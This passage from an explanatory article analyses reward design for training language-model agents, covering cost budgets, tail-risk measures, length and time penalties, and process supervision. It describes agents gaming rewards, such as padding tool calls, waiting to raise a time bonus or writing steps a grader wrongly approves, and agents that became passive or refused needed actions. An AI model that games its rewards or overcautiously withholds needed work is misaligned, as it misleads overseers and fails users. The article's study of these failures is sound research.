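The self-adjusting charge seems to have contributed little to this. On one task, holding the charge fixed lowered collision-free success only from 48% to 46%, and raised overall success from 60% to 68%. With a step size of 0.05, an average cost of 0.3 would raise the charge by just 0.005 per update, and training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. The starting charge therefore mattered a lot, with collision-free success of 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

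The researchers also tested AEGIS, a filter that corrects the arm's actions while it is moving. Collision-free success was 28.5% with AEGIS, down from 39.0% for the same kind of model without a filter, because the arm finished far fewer tasks. Blocking worked much better in the buildings, where a simple heat equation could predict the effect of each action.

### What an average budget misses

Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 on every run, and another has a cost of 100 once in a hundred runs and zero otherwise. Both have an average cost of 1, so any budget on average cost either allows both or rules out both. But if a cost of 100 means a leak of the whole customer database, the company probably doesn't consider the two policies equally acceptable.

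Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs. At the 95% level, it covers the worst 5%. For the second policy, the worst five runs in a hundred are one that costs 100 and four that cost nothing, which gives an average of 20. The general formula for a random cost C at level α is

CVaR_α(C) = min over v of { v + E[max(0, C − v)] / (1 − α) }.

For the second policy at the 95% level, the minimum is at v = 0, where the formula gives (0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = 20.

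| Measure | Always costs 1 | Costs 100 once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 100 |

A budget of 5 on the worst 5% of runs allows the steady policy and rules out the dangerous one. The 95th percentile, or value at risk, makes the dangerous policy look safer because it ignores how bad the worst runs are.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, similarly penalise only the part of each run's cost that exceeds the budget, so low-cost runs can't offset high-cost ones. They compared this with an ordinary average budget on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Under the average budget, the car's mean cost was just below the limit, but many runs exceeded it, some reaching more than twice the limit. Under the stricter rule, the expected excess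 was almost zero, with a fairly small loss of reward. At the extreme, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that an infinite penalty on over-budget runs is equivalent to forbidding them.

Tail measures need a lot of data. If a disaster occurs in one of every hundred attempts on average, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing none, so the agent may train for some time before it receives a penalty for one.

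### Penalties on parts of an attempt

Language models make smaller mistakes far more often, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. When a model is trained on results, every word of a successful attempt gets the same advantage, including any faulty tool calls. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026), a report on a family of models that work as agents, gives this as the reason for its "segment-level" penalties, where a segment is one turn in an attempt. Rules flag badly formatted output, invalid tool names and malformed arguments.

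The effect of a flag depends on whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose a training batch contains one successful attempt with an advantage of +1 and one failed attempt with an advantage of −1. Each has 100 tokens, and 10 of them are flagged.

- In the successful attempt, the flagged tokens get 0 instead of +1. The other 90 rise to +1.11, so the total stays at 100.
- In the failed attempt, the flagged tokens get a multiple of the usual penalty, say −2. The other 90 are reduced to −0.89, so the total stays at −100.

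Xiaomi keeps the totals constant, within limits, because too much negative pressure can make a model's output increasingly random. As a result, a faulty call in a successful attempt is neither reinforced nor punished. Xiaomi also penalizes length, but it reports no comparison run without these penalties, so it is hard to tell how much they helped.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A cost function covers only the hazards that someone thought to include. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalised language-model agents for destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories, while rewarding them for finishing the task. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. But the researchers wrote the rules by hand, so an agent that found an unlisted way to destroy files would have incurred no penalty.

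Developers can extend the list during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties as new unwanted behaviors appear, such as one for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" at step 10 in creative writing. Before training, Xiaomi used an agent solely to find ways of cheating in each task environment. The agent found many that the developers had missed, and they repaired the environments until it found no more. They also audited attempts during training, and the share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2%.

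These methods still rely on a person or a model noticing the problem. For serious hazards, a company can instead block every action except those on an approved list. This blocks unforeseen hazards by default, along with many harmless actions that nobody thought to permit.

### Agents that stop acting

Heavy charges can also teach an agent to do nothing. Li and Shi trained a theorem-proving model with a charge for each failed step and no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to roughly zero in all three runs.

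The same pressure can arise even when the payoff rewards success, if the task is too hard. Suppose all eight attempts at a repair fail, seven after a risky command and one after doing nothing. The idle attempt has the highest score and gets an advantage of 2.65, so training reinforces doing nothing.

Li and Shi recommend keeping the reward for results as the main incentive and charging only for specific, checkable actions, never for a lack of progress. They also give credit for the safe alternative, such as checking a file before changing it. Training can reinforce that alternative only after the model tries it, so they add a few demonstrations. In one test, an agent had to request access before it could write to a protected file. It never requested access under any of the reward schemes, but a single demonstration solved the problem.

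With these precautions, the agents that learned to avoid destructive commands did not become passive. They carried out about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with 4 for agents rewarded only for results. But both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so this test provides little evidence of how the charge would affect a capable agent's performance. The precautions also depend on well-chosen rules. In simulated airline customer service, a general rule about confirming before acting led the model to stop taking the risky actions, including those that customers needed.

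### Small steps that add up

Suppose a rule blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of causing a leak, and the repair agent makes ten database queries with a 1% chance each. The rule allows every query, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

A budget for the whole attempt catches this, especially if the agent can observe how much of the budget it has already used. Moghimi and Ávila Pires include a running total of costs in their agent's observations. After four queries at 0.01 each, an agent with a budget of 0.05 could use that total to limit itself to one more query.

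A running total doesn't help if the recorded charge for each step is zero. One query might fetch customers' names and another their card numbers, each harmless alone but dangerous in the same file. To charge for the combination, a person or an automated system has to judge the whole sequence of steps. If that happens only after the attempt is over, the charge can discourage later leaks but can't prevent the first.

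## Time costs and speed limits

A reward for correct answers usually doesn't depend on their length. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a correct answer of 50 tokens gets the same reward as one of 2,000. A model therefore loses no reward by reasoning longer, and it gains if the extra reasoning makes a correct answer even slightly more likely. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, call the resulting growth in answers length inflation. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on checked maths answers, its average answer on the MATH-500 problems grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. But on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, the same training shortened the average answer from 13,213 tokens to 11,079.

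The training algorithm can add to the problem. Standard GRPO divides each answer's effect on the weights by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token in a 500-token answer is discouraged four times as strongly as each token in a 2,000-token one, so training discourages long failures less per token. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) removes this division for that reason.

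### A charge for each token

The simplest remedy is a time cost on text. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which a correct answer of ℓ tokens earns 1 − gℓ, where g is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns 0.

Suppose a model can answer a question in 1,000 tokens with a 60% chance of being right, or in 4,000 tokens with an 80% chance. A correct answer earns 1 minus a charge of 0.0001 per token, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The short method then has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the long one 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the charge favours the less accurate method. Halving the charge makes the long method better, with an expected reward of 0.64 against 0.57. The two methods are equal at a charge of about 0.000077 per token.

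The same charge of 0.0001 would make any correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens score worse than a wrong one. The AIME24 answers above averaged more than that, so a rate that looks negligible on ordinary problems could make the hardest ones not worth solving.

### When only length counts

Choosing a small g doesn't necessarily keep the charge small. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, and their lengths have an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The rewards then have an average of 1 − gm and a standard deviation of gs, so the group-relative advantage of an answer of length ℓ is

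[(1 − gℓ) − (1 − gm)] / gs = −(ℓ − m)/s.

The charge g has cancelled out. If four answers have 1,000 tokens and four have 1,040, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. When half the group fails, correct answers also get +1 and wrong ones −1. At a charge of 0.0001 per token, the designer meant the 40-token difference to matter by only 0.004 points.

An advantage normalised within a group of G answers can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for the groups of 16 that Lee and colleagues use. They are therefore wrong to argue that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge. The problem is that the pressure to shorten answers doesn't fade as the differences in length become trivial.

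This pressure should do the most damage on easy questions, because a model gets those right every time. Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, once for correctness alone and once with a length penalty, and their results fit that prediction. The two runs also used slightly different algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

| Test, easiest first | Correctness only | With length charge |
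|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 76.1%, 421 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 4,166 tokens | 84.3%, 3,069 tokens |
| AMC23 | 76.1%, 6,953 tokens | 74.5%, 5,336 tokens |
| AIME25 | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens |

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with a method that penalizes each correct answer according to how many standard deviations its length is from the group's average. At the stronger of two settings, accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% after ordinary training. On the much harder AIME24 problems, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 41.3% and 41.0%.

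### What strong charges do

In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a long correct answer should earn. Their method records the length of the shortest correct answer so far to each training problem. A correct answer within 10% of that length earns 1, a longer correct answer earns a reduced reward, and a wrong answer earns 0. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four levels of the reduced reward.

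| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME24 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9%, 12,019 tokens | 81.0%, 4,636 tokens |
| 0.7 | 35.8%, 7,557 tokens | 84.8%, 2,343 tokens |
| 0.5 | 28.8%, 5,350 tokens | 82.2%, 1,417 tokens |
| 0.3 | 16.9%, 2,781 tokens | 70.4%, 651 tokens |
| 0 | 7.92%, 1,510 tokens | 43.6%, 314 tokens |

At 0, a long correct answer earns no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to give short answers that were mostly wrong. The record for the shortest correct answer to a problem can also only get shorter. If the model once guesses the right answer in 50 tokens, any later solution to that problem longer than 55 tokens counts as long, even if its reasoning is sound.

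The mildest setting shortened answers by 37% on AIME24 and raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Training also rewarded correctness, so the shorter answers may not have caused the improvement. Bian and colleagues left a matched comparison with ordinary training for later work.

Their analysis gives the most direct evidence on whether a length charge cuts checking first. They counted words that often mark hesitation or self-correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". At the 0.5 setting, these words became 78.8% less frequent overall ("Wait" fell by 86%), while the number of reasoning steps fell by 63.1%. The model therefore used about 43% fewer such words per step, which suggests that it cut second thoughts more than the rest of its reasoning. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.3%, so much of the lost text was probably redundant on these problems. However,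 "But" doesn't always introduce a check, and a word count can't show whether the remaining checks still catch errors.

Short answers can also leave more tokens for another kind of checking, which is to attempt a problem many times and take the most common answer. When Bian and colleagues did this on AIME24, the original model stopped improving at about 33.3%, while the trained model reached 50.0% with 512 attempts. With a limit of 200,000 tokens per problem, the trained model was 12.2 percentage points ahead.

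### Which answers the charge should compare

Peng and colleagues identify two faults in the basic charge. One, which they call dilution of the length baseline, arises because wrong answers earn 0 and pull down the group's average. If a share q of the answers are correct and those have an average length of m, then before any division by the spread, a correct answer of length ℓ has an advantage of

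(1 − q) − g(ℓ − qm).

The formula compares the answer's length with qm instead of m. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, each with 4,000 tokens, and g is 0.0001. The formula compares 4,000 with 1,000, so each correct answer loses 0.3 of its 0.75 advantage, even though neither is longer than the other. If all eight attempts were correct at that length, none would lose anything. So the charge is heaviest when few attempts succeed. However, dividing by the spread makes both advantages 1.73, the same as with no charge, so this fault matters mainly for algorithms that skip the division.

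The other fault, the difficulty-penalty mismatch, is that the same length penalty applies to every problem. A penalty low enough to permit long reasoning on a hard problem may be too low to discourage padding on an easy one. Peng and colleagues therefore compare the lengths of correct answers only with each other and multiply the penalty by the share of attempts at the problem that succeeded. With both changes, the model scored 26.5% on AIME25 with 14% fewer tokens than after training for correctness alone, and 85.0% on GSM8K with 37% fewer. Removing the difficulty adjustment lowered accuracy on AIME25 to 21.9%, its level before training, but hardly changed accuracy on MATH-500. Peng and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty could still lead a model to skip necessary verification on very hard problems, though they didn't count verification steps.

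Some designers apply the length penalty to wrong answers too. If all eight attempts fail, their scores differ only because of length, so training reinforces the shortest failure and the model learns to give up sooner on problems it can't yet solve. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, all eight failures score 0 and the group has no effect on training.

Lee and colleagues compared rewards that depend on answer length, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model that initially scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per answer. After 1,200 training steps with a length penalty on every answer, right or wrong, it scored 68.0% with 561 tokens. All eight reward designs with a gradual length term for wrong answers collapsed in this way. Of the six designs that applied length terms only to correct answers or used a fixed cut-off, only one collapsed.

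Lee and colleagues report that even a weight of 0.01 on the length of wrong answers caused a collapse. These runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the printed formula for them subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which is the opposite of what their explanation requires.

Charging only correct answers for length also failed in one of two runs that differed only in their random starting point. One run finished at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens, and the other fell to 59.6% with 591. When every answer in a group is correct, training still favours brevity, whatever the size of the charge. Lee and colleagues' remedy resembles the self-adjusting charge in the previous section. The reward for brevity starts small, grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% when accuracy drops by 2 percentage points or more. The model scored 88.4% with 2,134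 tokens when trained with this reward and a length target that follows its recent answers. Its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale still fell, from 78.4% to 74.6%.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues scale the reward by length instead of subtracting a charge. They multiply it by

1 / (1 + αℓ/m),

where m is the average length of all the answers in the group and α is 0.33. A correct answer of average length earns 0.75, and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so a model can't make up for an error by being brief. With right-or-wrong scoring, a charge on correct answers alone has the same property, but multiplication also works when scores vary continuously, as they do for the quality of a conversation.

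Multiplication doesn't prevent normalisation from magnifying small differences in length. Li and colleagues therefore discard any group in which every answer earns the maximum. They also choose α so that, in nearly all groups, a top-scoring answer of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero. Longer correct answers can still have a negative advantage, particularly when 15 of 16 answers are right.

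On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after ordinary training. On MATH-500, it scored 94.0% with 1,764 tokens, about a third as many as after ordinary training. Several rival methods produced shorter answers on AIME24 but scored below the original model. The comparison with ordinary training is fairer because the rivals were published models with their own training runs.

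The problem is clearer in chat models, because the models that score conversations often give long replies higher scores. On one chat test, ordinary training doubled an 8-billion-parameter model's average reply length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaling, replies averaged 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher. Li and colleagues advise developers to watch for excessive shortening in safety-critical work, where people may need the full reasoning to verify an answer.

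### Budgets stated at the start

An agent also uses tool calls and turns. Lamb and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to work within a budget that changed from task to task. In the main experiments, the agents wrote code to carry out requests in simulated apps. They saw the total budget in the prompt and the remaining budget at each turn.

Even when told its budget and given 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model finished only 37% of tasks within budget. Lamb and colleagues then compared ten rules for rewarding a model for staying within budget. The last column shows the average gap between each rule and the best rule at each budget, in percentage points of tasks finished successfully within budget.

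| Rule | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Self-adjusting charge for overspending, plus a charge for its size | 2.92 |
| Success counts only within budget; everything else earns 0 | 3.33 |
| Charge for spending from the first action | 3.75 |
| As in the second row, but any overspending earns −1 | 6.00 |
| Training attempts stop at the budget | 7.56 |

The penalty of −1 generally produced the best compliance but fewer successes. An agent that can stop and score 0 gains from continuing only if its chance of succeeding within budget exceeds 50%, as with a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer. Most comparisons used a single training run, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

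Lamb and colleagues measured how many app calls an agent made per turn but didn't count checks, so their results don't directly show whether the agents saved turns by checking less. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per turn at every budget. Three of the budget-trained agents made around 1.9 with a 10-turn budget and around 1.5 or 1.6 with a 32-turn budget. The prompt had advised all the agents to combine calls. Combining calls saves turns, but it can also mean committing to a second action before seeing the result of the first. A budget on calls instead gives agents a reason to skip checks, because a call to confirm a payment uses as much of the budget as the payment itself.

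None of the trained agents stayed within budget every time. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a hard cutoff.

### Elapsed time

Text length is a poor measure of time when tools are slow. An agent that writes two lines and starts an hour-long test has used an hour. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, therefore count the seconds an agent spends writing and waiting for tools. Late answers earn nothing, and wrong answers on time earn a small fixed reward. Correct answers on time earn more, plus a bonus proportional to

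sin(π/2 × t/T),

where t is the time used and T is the time allowed. An agent that answers correctly at half-time gets 71% of the bonus, and one that uses 90% of the time gets 99%. The reward thus combines a deadline with an incentive to use the time available.

The researchers gave models three quarters of the time they normally took. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B finished 30.0% on time and got 26.7% right. A trained model of the same size finished 53.3% on time and got 33.3% right. The share of on-time answers that were correct fell from 89% to about 62%. The trained model may have checked its work less, or it may have finished harder problems that Qwen3-8B did not. The share rose on MATH and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so there is no consistent sign that hurrying made answers less careful. Training also included a million worked examples with time limits, so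 the results don't show how much the reward contributed.

Time limits can also change which model is best. In a text game with instant responses and 50 to 120 seconds to play, an 8-billion-parameter model beat models of 14 and 32 billion because it could make more moves. When the game took about 50 seconds to respond to each move, the models' own speed hardly affected the number of moves, and the largest model did best. Slow checks use up time just as slow tools do. Under a tight deadline, running a full test suite uses far more of an agent's time than a quick look at the code, even though both count as one call.

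### Charges for unnecessary calls

A developer can also charge only for tool calls that serve no purpose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, first showed how an outcome reward lets such calls persist. They trained an agent on factual questions, which often need a web search, and on maths problems, which don't. In one experiment, every factual question began with a meaningless label resembling a web index, which the agent came to associate with searching. When school maths problems carried the same label, its search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without it. An agent can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly, so a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage the search.

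A small language model then classified each call as necessary or unnecessary, and each unnecessary call incurred a 0.5-point deduction. The search rate on labelled problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

Yang and colleagues count a tool call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it, so calls made for convenience are unnecessary. Under that rule, a model could lose half a point for running code to confirm a sum it had already worked out by hand. Three such penalties would outweigh the one point for a correct answer. The experiment measured unwanted searches, not checks, so it doesn't show whether models still made useful checks. A developer who wants to keep those checks would need to tell the judge to allow calls that test an answer.

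### Requiring a minimum amount of work

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models built for programming, describes the opposite device. During training, a series of checks runs on each finished attempt, and the first one that fails sets the reward:

1. A badly formatted tool call earns −0.1.
2. Stopping before a minimum number of tool calls earns −0.1.
3. Running out of time or steps earns 0.
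4. The task's own tests then give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A penalty of 0.05 also applies to the text of any step whose tool call produces an error. Poolside tuned the minimum to discourage agents from giving up before verifying their solution.

An agent that fails after making enough calls (an honest failure) earns 0, which is more than it would earn by quitting early. Suppose that, of eight attempts of equal length, one succeeds, one quits early and six are honest failures. Poolside subtracts the average of the other seven rewards from each reward and doesn't divide by the spread. The early quitter gets an advantage of −0.24, and each honest failure gets −0.13. If Poolside did divide by the spread, a lone early quitter among seven honest failures would get −2.65, the same as a lone wrong answer among seven correct ones.

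The reward rule checks the minimum number of calls before the test results, so an agent that correctly fixes a one-line bug in too few calls earns −0.1. It can avoid this by listing the same directory several times. Those calls count toward the minimum and don't incur the penalty for errors because they succeed. If a developer added a penalty for time, the agent would do best to pad with the quickest calls. Poolside's account of the reward includes no comparison without the minimum, so it doesn't show whether the rule led to more verification or just more calls.

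Other pacing rules have similar loopholes. Ma and colleagues' bonus for using time goes only to correct answers, so an agent can't earn it by idling through a task it can't solve. But an agent that already has the right answer can increase its bonus by waiting. Li and colleagues also describe a method that penalizes any departure from a target length, so an answer 500 tokens too short gets the same penalty as one 500 tokens too long. A model with a short answer can reach the target by restating the question.

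A stricter rule could require a particular check, such as running a test after the last edit, but an agent could still meet it with a test that always passes. Even genuine checks may achieve little when they are compulsory. In Yi and Song's experiments, described earlier, requiring a check before every submission barely improved accuracy.

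## Grading each step of the reasoning

A rule that requires three checks is satisfied equally by empty checks and useful ones. Process supervision instead has a person or a program judge whether each step is any good. Most of the research is on mathematics, where a step is usually one line of a written solution.

### Where the step labels come from

The most direct method is to ask people. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a school maths problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the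 data because some annotators often disagreed with others and some problems were ambiguous. This left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder competition problems. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had wrong final answers but high ratings from the current version of the grader, since the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a later simulation, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to train an equally good grader as choosing them in roughly this way.

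A cheaper method replaces human labellers with a model, which finishes the solution many times from a given step. The step counts as good if some of those attempts reach the known answer. But a solver can sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step, as Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. A repair agent might misdiagnose the billing bug and still find the fix later by chance. They report results for two graders built on the same 7-billion-parameter maths model and tested on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The grader trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on labels from repeated attempts scored 28.9. The two sets of labels covered different solutions, so the labelling method may not explain the whole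 gap.

### From labels to scores

A process reward model is usually a language model that learns to predict the label after each step. The usual alternative is an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right.

Developers can use either kind of grader to choose among finished answers or to train the solver. Uesato and colleagues did both. To choose an answer, they had the solver write 96 solutions and used the grader's scores to decide which one to submit. To train with the process reward model, they had the solver propose 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score without considering where it led, and repeated this until the solution was complete. They then trained the solver to imitate the resulting solutions.

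To compare whole solutions, the grader must combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. Five steps at 0.98 give a product of 0.90, and if one step drops to 0.30, the product falls to 0.28. An average would fall only from 0.98 to 0.84, so a solution with a fatal error would still look good. *The Critical Horizon* gives an example with 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%.

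Multiplying the step scores introduces its own bias, because every extra step lowers the product. Twenty steps scored at 0.98 each give a total of 0.67, so a solution that spells out every line can score lower than a terse one that is no more reliable.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. For example, one solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer. Human raters estimated the trace error from 200 solutions per model.

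All the models came from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Some began with only five worked examples in the prompt. Others first learned to imitate human-written solutions. The researchers count this imitation as process supervision because a written solution shows every step.

| Start | Further training on | Method of choosing among 96 answers | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
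| Five examples | Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Five examples | Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Nothing | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Human solutions | Nothing | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
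| Human solutions | Final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Nothing | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The final-answer error rates support the paper's claim that outcome feedback is enough for correct answers. With a majority vote, training on final answers from five examples had an error rate of 23.5%, nearly as good as the 22.3% from imitating human solutions. It also needed only a few tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds.

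The paper's table doesn't support its better-known claim, which is about the reasoning steps. According to the paper, models trained directly on final answers had a trace error of at least 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. But the table shows two models trained on final answers with errors below 12.4%, and one, at 3.7%, matched the process-based methods. Both had started from human solutions, so the gap is due at least as much to how the models started as to what the later training rewarded.

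The measurements are also rough. The raters often disagreed, so the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough. The figures between 3.4% and 3.8% differ by less than one solution in 200.

The choice of grader made a clearer difference. For the model that had only imitated human solutions, replacing the majority vote with an outcome reward model cut the trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, and a process reward model cut it only a little further, to 3.5%. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to assess the steps, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

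These results date from 2022. In 2026, a 0.6-billion-parameter model with outcome training reached 76% on the same kind of problem, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter model's majority vote over 96 attempts.

### A better judge of finished answers

Lightman and colleagues tested graders on harder problems and with far more labels. A single solver, based on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Each grader picked the solution it rated highest, and a program checked the answer. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

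A similar test used 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths, with 100 solutions to each. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, the outcome reward model for 63.8% and the majority vote for 61.3%.

However, the two graders were trained on different data. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the process reward model had mostly persuasive wrong ones. The researchers therefore also ran the smaller experiment mentioned earlier, in which small graders were trained on identical solutions and the large process reward model supplied both the step labels and the outcome labels. The graders trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

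That experiment also separates two advantages of process supervision, which judges a solution by its reasoning and shows where the first mistake is. Some of the small graders were trained on the large model's judgment of the whole solution. They did better than graders trained on a check of the final answer, because that check also accepts right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Graders trained on the location of the first mistake did better still.

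Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the solver in these experiments, so the 78.2% is evidence that the grader chose well among answers from a solver that had not learned from the grader's scores. A solver trained on those scores may learn to write steps that the grader wrongly approves.

### Can totals replace step labels?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue that learning from outcome supervision is not fundamentally harder than learning from step-by-step supervision. Suppose a repair has two stages, and the agent can use method A or B for the first and C or D for the second. Attempts that use A and C earn 1.0 points, those with A and D earn 0.6, and those with B and C earn 0.7. If each total is the sum of a score for each stage, B must be worth 0.3 less than A, and D 0.4 less than C, even though nobody has scored the stages individually.

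Their method does this on a large scale. It finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then trains on them as if someone had supplied step labels. For any given policy, the error in its estimated value is at most roughly

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, |ℛ| the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling the number of steps could multiply the attempts needed by eight, if C stays the same. This is polynomial growth, which is expensive but much slower than exponential growth.

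The remaining term, C, measures how well the recorded attempts cover the policy. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes some action in some situation to how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose an agent goes through 20 stages with two options at each, and the recorded attempts chose at random. A policy that always takes the first option takes each of those actions twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so C is 2. But a random attempt would match that policy's whole trajectory only about once in a million tries. A simpler analysis would need the recorded attempts to cover whole trajectories, and the paper's main technical achievement is avoiding that requirement.

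The saving depends on different trajectories passing through the same situations, so that an agent at stage 12, for example, is in the same position whatever it did earlier. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the situation is normally the entire text so far, and two attempts hardly ever share one after the first few words. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, when they discuss training on human preferences, that C then becomes essentially as large as the ratio for whole trajectories. The theorem therefore guarantees much less for ordinary language-model training than the paper's title suggests.

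A more basic limit is that the theorem defines the total as the sum of the true step rewards, so outcome supervision and process supervision measure the same objective in more or less detail. That total would include any charge for commands on the live database, but a hidden test of the finished patch would not. If the commands didn't affect the patch, no number of test results would reveal the charge. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a designer who values the process itself but scores only the result.

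The paper also applies to step scores derived from outcomes. It proves that the best policy stays best when a designer rewards each action by its advantage, meaning how much the action improves the expected result over what some reference policy would usually get from that point. If the designer rewards the expected result itself, which is what labels from continuations estimate, that policy may no longer be best.

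### How fast the signal fades

*The Critical Horizon*, by Seyed Emadi, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about outcome feedback. Suppose a learner wants to know whether an early step was good or bad, and sees only whether each attempt succeeded. The two versions of the step lead to different situations, and Δ² measures how different they are. Each later step then blurs the difference, leaving at most a share η of it. If d steps remain before the end, the number of attempts needed to tell the versions apart is at least roughly

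n ≈ 1 / (η^d × Δ²).

With Δ² = 0.1, this gives:

| Steps left before the end | Attempts needed, η = 0.9 | Attempts needed, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 354 |
| 50 | 1,940 | 556 million |
| 100 | 377,000 | 31 quadrillion |

With a million attempts, a learner could judge steps up to about 110 from the end at η = 0.9, but only 32 at η = 0.7. If the results of attempts run from the same point have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them carries no more information than ten independent attempts. Checking the work partway through restarts the decay, so a 200-step task would need only one check, in the middle, at η = 0.9 and about six at η = 0.7.

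The two papers don't contradict each other. Emadi notes that the earlier guarantee requires the coverage term C to stay bounded, whereas in this setting C grows exponentially with the length of the task. A developer would have to estimate η to judge which paper's assumptions better describe a given training run.

The faded signal is also less of a concern because, if outcomes barely reveal whether a step was good, the step can't have changed them much. At η = 0.9, with 100 steps to go and a success rate of about 50%, the bad version of the step changes that rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, presumably because later steps repair most of the damage. Someone who cares only about results loses little by missing one such error, although many of them could add up. But someone who objects to the step itself, such as a needless look at customers' card numbers, still needs to know whether it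 happened, and the outcomes would barely show that.

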